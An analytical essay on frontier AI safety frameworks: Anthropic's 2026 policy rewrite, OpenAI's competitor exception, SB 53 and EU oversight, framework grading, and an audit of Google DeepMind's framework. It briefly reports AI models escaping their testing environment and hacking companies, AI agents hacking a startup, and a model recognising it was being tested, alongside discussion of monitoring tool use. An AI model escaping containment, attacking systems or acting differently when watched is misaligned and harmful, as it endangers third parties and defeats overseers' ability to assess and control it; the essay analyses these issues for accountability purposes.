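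### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. *Version 3.0* (2026) removed this commitment.

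The old promise had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent protections had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic would then make the case for regulation to the US government. The exception was in a footnote, so people who read only the opening would not have known about it.

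Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle, and that the rewrite changed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind. This matters because Anthropic rarely knows for certain what its rivals are doing, and that uncertainty now leaves the weaker safeguards in place instead of the strong ones.

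An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the pause commitment. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

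The first two promises apply when Anthropic would lose least by pausing, because it is well ahead or its competitors are careful. More likely, several companies will be close together and at least one will be careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, though it would "strongly consider" doing so.

Anthropic also reduced its thresholds for AI research from two to one. On February 10, 2026, it reported that it was finding it harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower threshold, the automation of entry-level research. Two weeks later, its new policy dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

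Anthropic had been working on the rewrite for about a year, so it didn't invent it to get Opus 4.6 past the threshold. Its new Risk Reports also include much of what would have been in the written case that crossing the threshold would have required. But Anthropic removed the threshold just as its staff were losing confidence that their models were below it, and it now only recommends that the industry make such a case.

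The company also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, as well as the mention of cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text, so they guessed that the company no longer considered these risks likely to be catastrophic.

### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic's main argument was the collective action problem described earlier: a careful company that stops alone may do little to reduce the total risk.

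Anthropic also found the thresholds much less clear than it had expected. It says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Even a laboratory trial left the question open, partly because newer models were available by the time it ended. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the uncertain evidence persuaded few of them, and American politics had moved toward competitiveness and growth.

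Anthropic also wanted to relieve the pressure on staff to conclude that models were below the thresholds, and it thought it might be unable to meet the higher safety standards on its own. According to a RAND report it cited, the top level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies.

That quotation supports only part of the change. It describes RAND's Level 5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Anthropic also turned Level 4 into a recommendation, although its old policy required roughly that level at the next stage. Level 4 may also be too expensive for one company, but Anthropic would need separate evidence for that.

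Anthropic's most persuasive point is that it could have kept the old promise and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but decided that this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Doing so would have been a clear case of goal substitution, because the original commitment would have stayed in the policy without constraining the company. Few outsiders would have noticed, since Anthropic had never fully defined those levels.

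### What the critics say

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the change, but became more favorable as they studied it. They see three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and add other measures.

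They still think the rewrite makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with an unacceptable risk, because a Risk Report that justifies such a release will draw less scrutiny than a broken promise would have. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports. They list some promises Anthropic could easily have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

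The loss of trust is harder to repair. Some people had relied on the promise to pause when deciding how to regard Anthropic, and they complained that the company had let them think the promise was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. Even if Anthropic can defend each part of the revision, people may give less weight to its later promises, including those that replaced the pause.

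Months later, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the change among his reasons to doubt Anthropic, alongside its heavy spending on speeding up AI research and a draft bill that would override parts of state law. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing decisions that had cost the company money, including aggressive biology filters and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly. These decisions show that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but the purpose of a promise is to let people know in advance when it will.

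In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, a leading company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, the company will probably act as though the model had crossed it. This is a fairly generous view of the companies' judgment, and Mowshowitz thinks their recent decisions have mostly been good. But if the prediction is correct, the written threshold has very little effect on what companies do, and outsiders have to trust the people applying it.

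### Rewording a threshold as models approach it

Anthropic has reworded its AI research threshold twice since February. Readers pointed out that the new text could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April the company chose the first meaning and said the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance.

The choice mattered because doubled productivity is easier to reach. Researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power, and good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff had put the median productivity gain from Opus 4.6 at 100%, or a doubling. If Anthropic had chosen doubled productivity as the meaning, its February model might already have crossed the threshold, as far as such estimates can be trusted.

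The July edit settled what progress must be compared with. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and would now gain only 6 without AI's help, because the easy improvements have run out. With AI's help they gain 12. That is twice the pace expected without AI but only 1.2 times the earlier pace, so it doesn't count.

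Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may continue. That reason seems reasonable.

The timing is more troubling. The edit took effect on July 8, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged the company's models as they stood a week later, on July 15. The report lists the new wording among the changes to the policy.

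In that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, so the threshold was not met. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculates that the figures in Anthropic's private version of the report imply a factor of 1.97. When the result is that close to 2, the exact wording of the threshold can decide whether it is met, and Anthropic had settled that wording a week earlier.

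### A promise replaced or a promise restated

The rewritten policy had its first real test in November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a November 10 filing for its stock market listing that it had met the AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions of the filing. In the November 2 version, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It based its November 10 determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold by itself.

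This is evidence for Anthropic's claim that people report danger more honestly when a finding doesn't force them to stop. Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have required at least Level 4 security, and without it Anthropic would have had to pause or use the exception. The company seems very unlikely to have volunteered such a finding under that rule nine days before its shares began trading. But securities law also punishes companies that hide important risks from investors, so the new policy may not be the only reason for the disclosure.

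The finding also shows that crossing the threshold now leads to much less than it once did. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Most of the measures its policy calls for were already on its Roadmap. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report on how well the company is following its policy, in a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

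The February rewrite appears to have weakened the overall promise honestly. Anthropic deleted the old sentence, explained why, and published stronger recommendations that readers can compare with its own plans. Goal substitution would have left the sentence in place. The company has also acted to some extent as though it believes its collective action argument, since Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

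The AI research threshold is a less favorable case. Anthropic removed the lower level when its models were close to it, and then twice chose the interpretation that was harder to meet. Each choice has a defensible reason, and the threshold did eventually trigger a finding, so the company had not made it impossible to meet. But the final text alone does not show that models might have crossed it months earlier under another reading.

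The rewrite also creates a new risk that the Roadmap goals will replace the broader aim, because only the goals have dates and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met the aim.

### OpenAI's exception for competitors

OpenAI's 2025 framework has an exception much like Anthropic's old one. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

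The requirement to announce the change is valuable because nobody could later present the lower standard as the original one. The last condition, that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, still allows a large cut. If a rival's filters stop 30% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 90%, OpenAI could lower its own to 31%. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent that, and OpenAI could argue that it meets this condition because attackers will use the rival's model anyway. OpenAI also has no corresponding commitment to raise its safeguards, like Anthropic's promise to try to match a better one.

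OpenAI instead moved toward stricter rules in August 2026, after the early evidence on Astra and the security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI would rewrite its framework with stricter safeguards, and that it had realized from the incident that its safety assumptions were not strong enough. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the whole field would have to coordinate on standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

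OpenAI made some of the changes immediately. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that monitors models as they use tools and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and some of Astra's training had to wait for more secure systems.

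This is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that a leading company would lose too much by acting alone. The general pause lasted two weeks, and Anthropic was worried about much longer ones. OpenAI also changed its rules while it was judging Astra, but the new requirements were stricter, and it still applied the existing Critical threshold when it made its decision in September. Loosening the rules at that point would have been alarming, so a rule against changing thresholds at such moments should apply only to changes that weaken them.

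### How the Clean Water Act limits backsliding

Congress wrote a rule of this kind into the Clean Water Act in 1987. A factory's discharge permit lasts at most five years, and the owner could use each renewal to ask for looser limits. Under the anti-backsliding rule, a new permit generally can't be less strict than the old one. The Act allows exceptions if:

- the factory has changed substantially since it got the permit
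- new information has appeared that would have justified a looser limit at the time, not counting revised regulations, guidance or test methods
- the permit writer made a technical mistake or misread the law
- events outside the owner's control make a looser limit necessary, and no reasonable remedy is available
- the owner has obtained one of certain special variances in the Act
- the owner installed the required equipment and ran it properly but still couldn't meet the limit

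In the last case, the new limit can reflect what the equipment achieved. Even under an exception, no permit can be looser than the current national standard for the industry, or so loose that the water would fail its quality standard. A separate provision allows some limits based on water quality to change, mainly where the water will still meet its standard or is already clean enough.

A rule like this would allow some of Anthropic's revisions more readily than others. In May 2026 the company reworded its threshold for novel weapons, which had been too broad if read literally. That change could qualify as fixing a technical mistake, but Mowshowitz fairly objects that the new text covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways it could help. A correction should remove the mistake without narrowing the threshold in other ways.

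The end of the pause commitment would probably not qualify. A reckless competitor might count as an event outside Anthropic's control, but by the company's own account that situation hadn't arisen. Nor had Anthropic built Level 4 security, run it properly and found that it fell short. It could have left the promise in place until one of these things happened. Waiting would have had drawbacks, because staff would have remained under pressure to find models below the thresholds, and the company would have been bound by a promise it doubted it could keep. Anthropic could have said so publicly while the promise was in force.

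The rule has a drawback in AI as well, because companies that can never relax a limit will resist strict ones from the start. Mowshowitz makes the same point about frameworks and concludes that companies should be able to loosen their rules on good evidence but should face a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a decision is pending.

### A procedure for revisions

A developer could adopt the following rules for its own framework:

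1. **State the commitment before and after.** For the February rewrite, Anthropic could have written: "Before, we promised not to train or deploy a model unless we could keep its risk acceptable. Now we may proceed when the risk is high, if we believe the benefits justify it." A reader should not have to compare two documents to learn this. If the company thinks the commitment is unchanged, it should explain how the new threshold protects it equally well.

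2. **Judge pending models by the old threshold.** Large developers nearly always have a model in testing, so a complete ban on changes would never end. Instead, the old wording should govern any model that already exists when the change takes effect, and the company should publish the result under both versions. For the July report, readers would then have known whether the edit affected the finding. Stricter wording could apply at once.

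3. **Publish the reasons in advance.** Anthropic's policy lets it publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Sixty days' notice for any weakening would give staff and outsiders time to object. The reasons should cover everything the company removes, including categories such as cyber operations.

4. **Weaken only on new evidence.** The company should identify what it has learned since it made the promise and why that would have led to a different threshold at the time. As in the Act, a new test method shouldn't be enough, because a company could choose a more forgiving test. It may correct a mistake, or accept what it can actually achieve after a documented attempt to meet the standard. If it relies on a competitor's behavior, it should name the behavior and restore the old threshold once the competitor improves.

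5. **Keep a floor.** No exception should let safeguards fall below those already protecting released models of similar capability. Anthropic has promised something close to this for its ASL-3 protections.

A company can repeal these rules as easily as any other part of a voluntary framework. It could make that harder by applying the same notice period to changes in the rules and requiring the consent of a body that doesn't answer to its executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer currently propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If changes that weaken the framework also needed the Trust's approval, the Trust could block them.

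## Checking from outside whether the commitment is being kept

Until recently, outsiders could do little more than criticize a developer for breaking or weakening its framework. Laws in California and New York and a code of practice in the European Union now give public authorities some power to check. They can most easily check whether a company followed its own framework, but compliance is only indirect evidence that the risk is low.

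### What the law requires

A law can require a developer to have a framework, to follow it, or to keep the risk acceptable. Only the last requirement matches the overarching commitment.

| Law or code | Have a framework? | Follow it? | Keep risk acceptable? | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, and publish it | Yes | No | The developer sets its thresholds; the attorney general can sue if it breaks its own framework |
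| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, and publish it | Yes | No | Much the same, with a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU code of practice, since August 2025 | Yes, and give it to the EU's AI Office | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign | The company sets and applies the criteria; the AI Office can dispute the result |

The main duties in the California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the use of models inside the company. The law doesn't specify where any of these thresholds should be.

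When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside testers were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The legislature says in the law's opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but this statement, like many purpose clauses, creates no duty.

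The part of SB 53 closest to the overall aim is its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company announced that a model's risk was very low while its staff had concluded otherwise, the attorney general could sue. But the ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against publishing any estimate of risk.

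The law also gives a company 30 days after materially changing its framework to publish the change and the reasons for it, so it could loosen a threshold and release a model before explaining why. Requiring a notice period before a company weakens its framework, as proposed earlier for voluntary frameworks, would close this gap.

A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with these duties. But it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

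New York nearly went further. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that version, a court could have ruled that a model was too dangerous even if the company had followed its framework perfectly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The usual objection to a ban is that nobody can know in advance what a court will consider unreasonable, and the history of ALARA suggests that this is a real drawback. But without the ban, the only standard for risk in either state is the one the company wrote itself.

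The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They can show that they comply by signing the code of practice, which commits them to define measurable levels for each risk, include a safety margin, and proceed with a model only if they find its risk acceptable. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents and test models itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The company still judges first whether a risk is acceptable, but a regulator can tell it that its criteria are too loose.

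### When following the document counts as compliance

A law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks, as SB 53 does, penalizes precise promises. In 2024, when its policy was purely voluntary, Anthropic finished testing its models three days late. Under the law, the same delay would break a promise to test every three months, while a promise to test "as appropriate" would be very hard to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers already used such phrases for important steps like pausing development. The paper came out just before SB 53 took effect, so the law didn't cause the vague wording, but it gives companies a reason to keep it.

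The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent decades studying a similar problem in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do to comply. Many employers responded by writing antidiscrimination policies and setting up grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Edelman argued in 1992 that an employer could use these to show respect for the law without changing much about whom it hired or promoted.

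In 2011, Edelman and four colleagues published a study of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat the existence of antidiscrimination policies and offices as evidence that an employer had complied, without asking whether they worked. Judges did this most when the people suing had little clout and when the case depended on something inside the company that was hard to observe. Edelman called the process legal endogeneity, because the regulated companies end up defining compliance.

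Both conditions apply to AI. The chance of a catastrophe is much harder to observe than a pattern of hiring, and a judge can easily confirm that a safety committee met. In one respect, SB 53 starts from the position that the courts Edelman studied eventually reached, because the legislature itself made the company's document the standard.

Edelman's team coded what judges wrote, so their study doesn't show how many of the policies the judges accepted were useless. Some of them did help. In a 2006 study of programs at 708 American workplaces over three decades, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, but making particular people or committees responsible for results was much more effective. A regulator reading a safety framework should therefore look for a named person or body with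 the authority to act.

The first public dispute over SB 53 began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards its framework required at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. They disagreed about what a passage in the framework meant, and a regulator could settle that without learning whether the model was safe to release.

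Templates can make it even easier to produce a document that looks complete. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a hypothetical developer might write, with headings such as "Qualified model evaluation teams" and "Promotion of a healthy risk culture". This is useful to a company that has never written a framework, but it would be just as useful to one that wanted to fill in the headings without changing its practices.

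### Separate frameworks for compliance

Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California's law and the EU code, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond them.

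Separating the voluntary policy from the legal framework may protect ambition. If every sentence of a voluntary policy could lead to a fine, lawyers would remove the ambitious ones. With two documents, a company can promise regulators what it is sure to deliver and still publish harder goals. But the separation may also create a lower standard that becomes the one that binds the company. It can break or rewrite the voluntary policy without breaching its legal framework, although the ban on misleading statements might still apply.

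OpenAI's legal document is stricter in places than its Preparedness Framework, so neither reading fits the two neatly. The legal document covers harm that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion, a much lower bar than the framework's, and adds harmful manipulation as a category. It also commits OpenAI to recording why a model's risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning, which is close to the earlier recommendation to list the conditions that would void a threshold.

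But its section on safety mitigations doesn't repeat the requirement to halt development at the Critical level. Its top cybersecurity tier uses almost the same words as Critical, so a model could reach that tier and the requirement to halt would appear only in the voluntary document.

The best evidence for which reading is right will come from cases where the voluntary policy requires more than the legal one. OpenAI's pause in August 2026, while it assessed Astra, somewhat supports the charitable reading. The evidence from Anthropic is more mixed. It published its reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause, but it had named a different document as its legal framework about two months earlier, so the withdrawal didn't change what it had promised under SB 53.

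### How outsiders grade frameworks

Researchers and advocacy groups also grade developers, and they can apply standards that aren't in the law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written at the nonprofit SaferAI in December 2025, scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

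| Area | Median score | Score for combining the best practice of every company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and judging risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, the part of a framework closest to the overarching commitment. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive in charge of risk. Governance has the largest gap between the median and the best available practice. It is also the area where companies could improve fastest, because other industries have governed risk this way for decades.

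The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers more than frameworks. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and survey answers collected up to June 3. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute published only the averages.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
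| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The last column covers a company's strategy for preventing AI from causing an existential catastrophe, along with its related research and monitoring. Every company with a passing grade for its framework got a lower grade in this column. We would expect this if developers were getting better at writing frameworks faster than at reducing the danger, but the reviewers may just have graded existential safety more strictly.

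Scores like these can also replace the goal. The SaferAI study acknowledges that it assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that documents may not reflect practice. A company could score about 54% by copying the best passages from its competitors' frameworks, without changing anything else. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found similar behavior among American law schools, some of which temporarily hired their own graduates to raise the employment rate used in a magazine's rankings.

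Ratings can also improve companies' behavior. In 2010 Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel reported that companies with poor environmental ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than other companies did. They could measure this because American factories must report their emissions separately from any rating. People who grade AI frameworks have no such independent measure, so they should at least check more than the framework's text. For example, they could randomly pick one release made after the framework was final and ask the company for records of how it applied each rule.

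### An audit in seven questions

The questions below are for regulators, board members and outside reviewers. They cover the points at which a threshold can replace the commitment, and answering each one requires evidence of what people decided as well as what the policy says.

| Question | Evidence of substitution | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Has anyone acted on the overall aim while a model satisfied every threshold? | Every recorded decision follows from a threshold | The developer delayed, restricted or changed a model that no threshold covered |
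| 2. Can an outsider trace each threshold to a level of harm? | Only the final level is public | The reasoning is public, with its estimates and the conditions that would void it |
| 3. What happens just below a threshold? | Staff treat the model as safe | Baseline safeguards, a margin and continued monitoring |
| 4. How does the developer handle unclear results? | It repeatedly picks the reading that triggers no duty | It applies safeguards until it can rule out a crossing |
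| 5. Does anyone estimate the risk that remains after safeguards? | A list of completed measures | A written argument that includes the evidence against it |
| 6. Did thresholds move shortly before a release? | Looser wording while a model was in testing | Stricter wording, or results published under both versions |
| 7. Who can stop a release? | Only people responsible for the launch, or nobody identifiable | A named body that has refused or delayed one |

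One bad answer doesn't prove much. For instance, a company whose models have never come near a threshold may have had no occasion to produce good evidence on the first question. Several bad answers about the same release would be much more telling.

### Google DeepMind's framework under the audit

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, is a good test case because it has had a published framework since May 2024 and reports on several models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is built around Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

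Google's reporting used to be weaker. Fortune (2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had promised this kind of transparency at the Seoul summit. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026, and the model's safety report is 217 pages long.

**Acting on the overall aim.** The framework does badly on this question. A model that reaches none of the levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk", because it shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This rule substitutes the levels for the overall aim, since nobody has to consider whether the levels missed something.

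Google's handling of Argon was better than the rule. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It added safeguards and limited the first release. The contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) show that, besides checking the model against each level, the company assessed loss of control and the automation of AI research more broadly.

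Safety may not have been the only reason for the limited release. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for early access to models, and wanted to avoid a dispute like the one over Anthropic's Mythos. The clearest evidence would be Google holding back a model that was well below every level, but there is no public example. Google did abandon a planned Gemini 3.5 Pro, but Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that it did so to concentrate on Gemini 4.

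**Tracing thresholds to harm.** Google describes a sensible method, which is to study how a model could lead to severe harm and set the level at the minimum abilities it would need to do so. But the framework never defines "severe". A model reaches the cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", which could mean almost any amount.

Google's framework measures how much a model helps against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. But when Google later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that competitors already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. The public can't trace any of the levels back to a tolerated amount of harm. The Argon report has sections on threat models, but Mowshowitz often couldn't tell what its scores meant.

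Google's new tracked levels are an improvement for models just below a threshold, because they require the company to assess the remaining risk at a lower level of capability. They cover weapons and a model's ability to evade oversight. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no tracked level, only an alert threshold set slightly before the critical one.

ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold in February 2026, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had in 2025, without reaching the critical level. If Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant, its response may include "updating the alert threshold". This could be a fair correction to a threshold that triggers too early, or it could suppress a valid warning. The framework doesn't require Google to publish such a change, so outsiders may not know that it has happened.

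Google also doesn't have to complete its full capability assessment of a new model until the model's first external release, although it may test earlier. Harm can occur before release. Engadget cites a September report in The Wall Street Journal that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies.

**Unclear results.** Google responded to uncertainty about Argon by adding safeguards, which counts in its favor. But "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" a level is an ambiguous finding. The framework required a safety case if Google treated Argon as having reached the critical levels, but not if Argon was only approaching them. Mowshowitz writes that Argon was also much more likely than earlier models to recognize that it was being tested, with unclear effects on the results.

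Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can tell which software flaws are exploitable. OpenAI's Astra scored 42.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. OpenAI had already classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Google opened Carbon to paying customers in November.

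This doesn't show that Google missed a threshold crossing, because the two companies define their thresholds differently, a single benchmark is a weak proxy, and Carbon's score comes from an external evaluation that, according to Google, tested the model without its guardrails. But the launch coverage reports scores but no finding on whether Carbon reached the critical level, so an auditor should ask for that finding first.

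Google requires an assessment of residual risk for any model that reaches a tracked or critical level, which is better than requiring a checklist. The framework's suggested factors, all optional, include how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. The Argon report describes tests of whether the safeguards cover dangerous requests and how easily people can get around them. Its assessment of loss of control has a section on key assumptions, which gives critics something specific to challenge.

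The standard is again weak. Google judges whether safeguards have reduced the risk to "an acceptable level" and says the decision should balance safety with innovation, but it doesn't define that level. It may also accept its security as adequate if it matches what other developers use for similar models, so Google could pass with poor security if the whole industry's security were poor. No heading in the Argon report's misuse chapters mentions a safety case, so readers can't tell from the headings whether Google wrote one.

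Google DeepMind lists the date of every version of its framework, so anyone can check whether it changed the framework shortly before releasing a model. Version 2.0 came out seven weeks before Gemini 2.5 Pro, and version 3.0 eight weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. Both models were probably in development or testing when those versions came out. Version 3.1 came out more than five months before Argon, though Google released smaller models in between.

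Most of the changes listed for version 3.1 were stricter, so its timing isn't suspicious in itself. Google added the tracked levels and raised its recommended security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Earlier revisions may have been less protective. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind among the companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and version 3.1 contains no explicit promise to pause. The version history lists the April changes but gives no reasons for them. Google DeepMind (2025) later added an explanation of the tracked levels to its post about version 3.0. Google hasn't published results for the same model under an old and a new version, so outsiders can't test whether any rewording changed a finding.

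Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a three-sentence section on governance, which frontierrisk calls thin in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google writes that its governance structure is "well-established and comprehensive", with clearly defined responsibilities, but doesn't name a person or committee. Elsewhere the framework leaves release decisions to "the appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute couldn't determine which body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of Google's executives.

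A grader who checked only whether Google has a governance section could give it credit, and the section may be enough for SB 53, which requires a company to describe how it approaches internal governance. But the section falls short on making particular people responsible, which Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly argue is valuable. Google reports independent outside testing of Argon for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but outside testers can only inform a decision that someone at Google makes.

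The EU's AI Office may be able to learn more. Google has signed the code of practice, and signatories must tell the office who is responsible for managing risk and must justify their decisions to proceed. The office could ask who approved Carbon's release in November, what estimate of the remaining risk they had seen, and whether they had the power to refuse.
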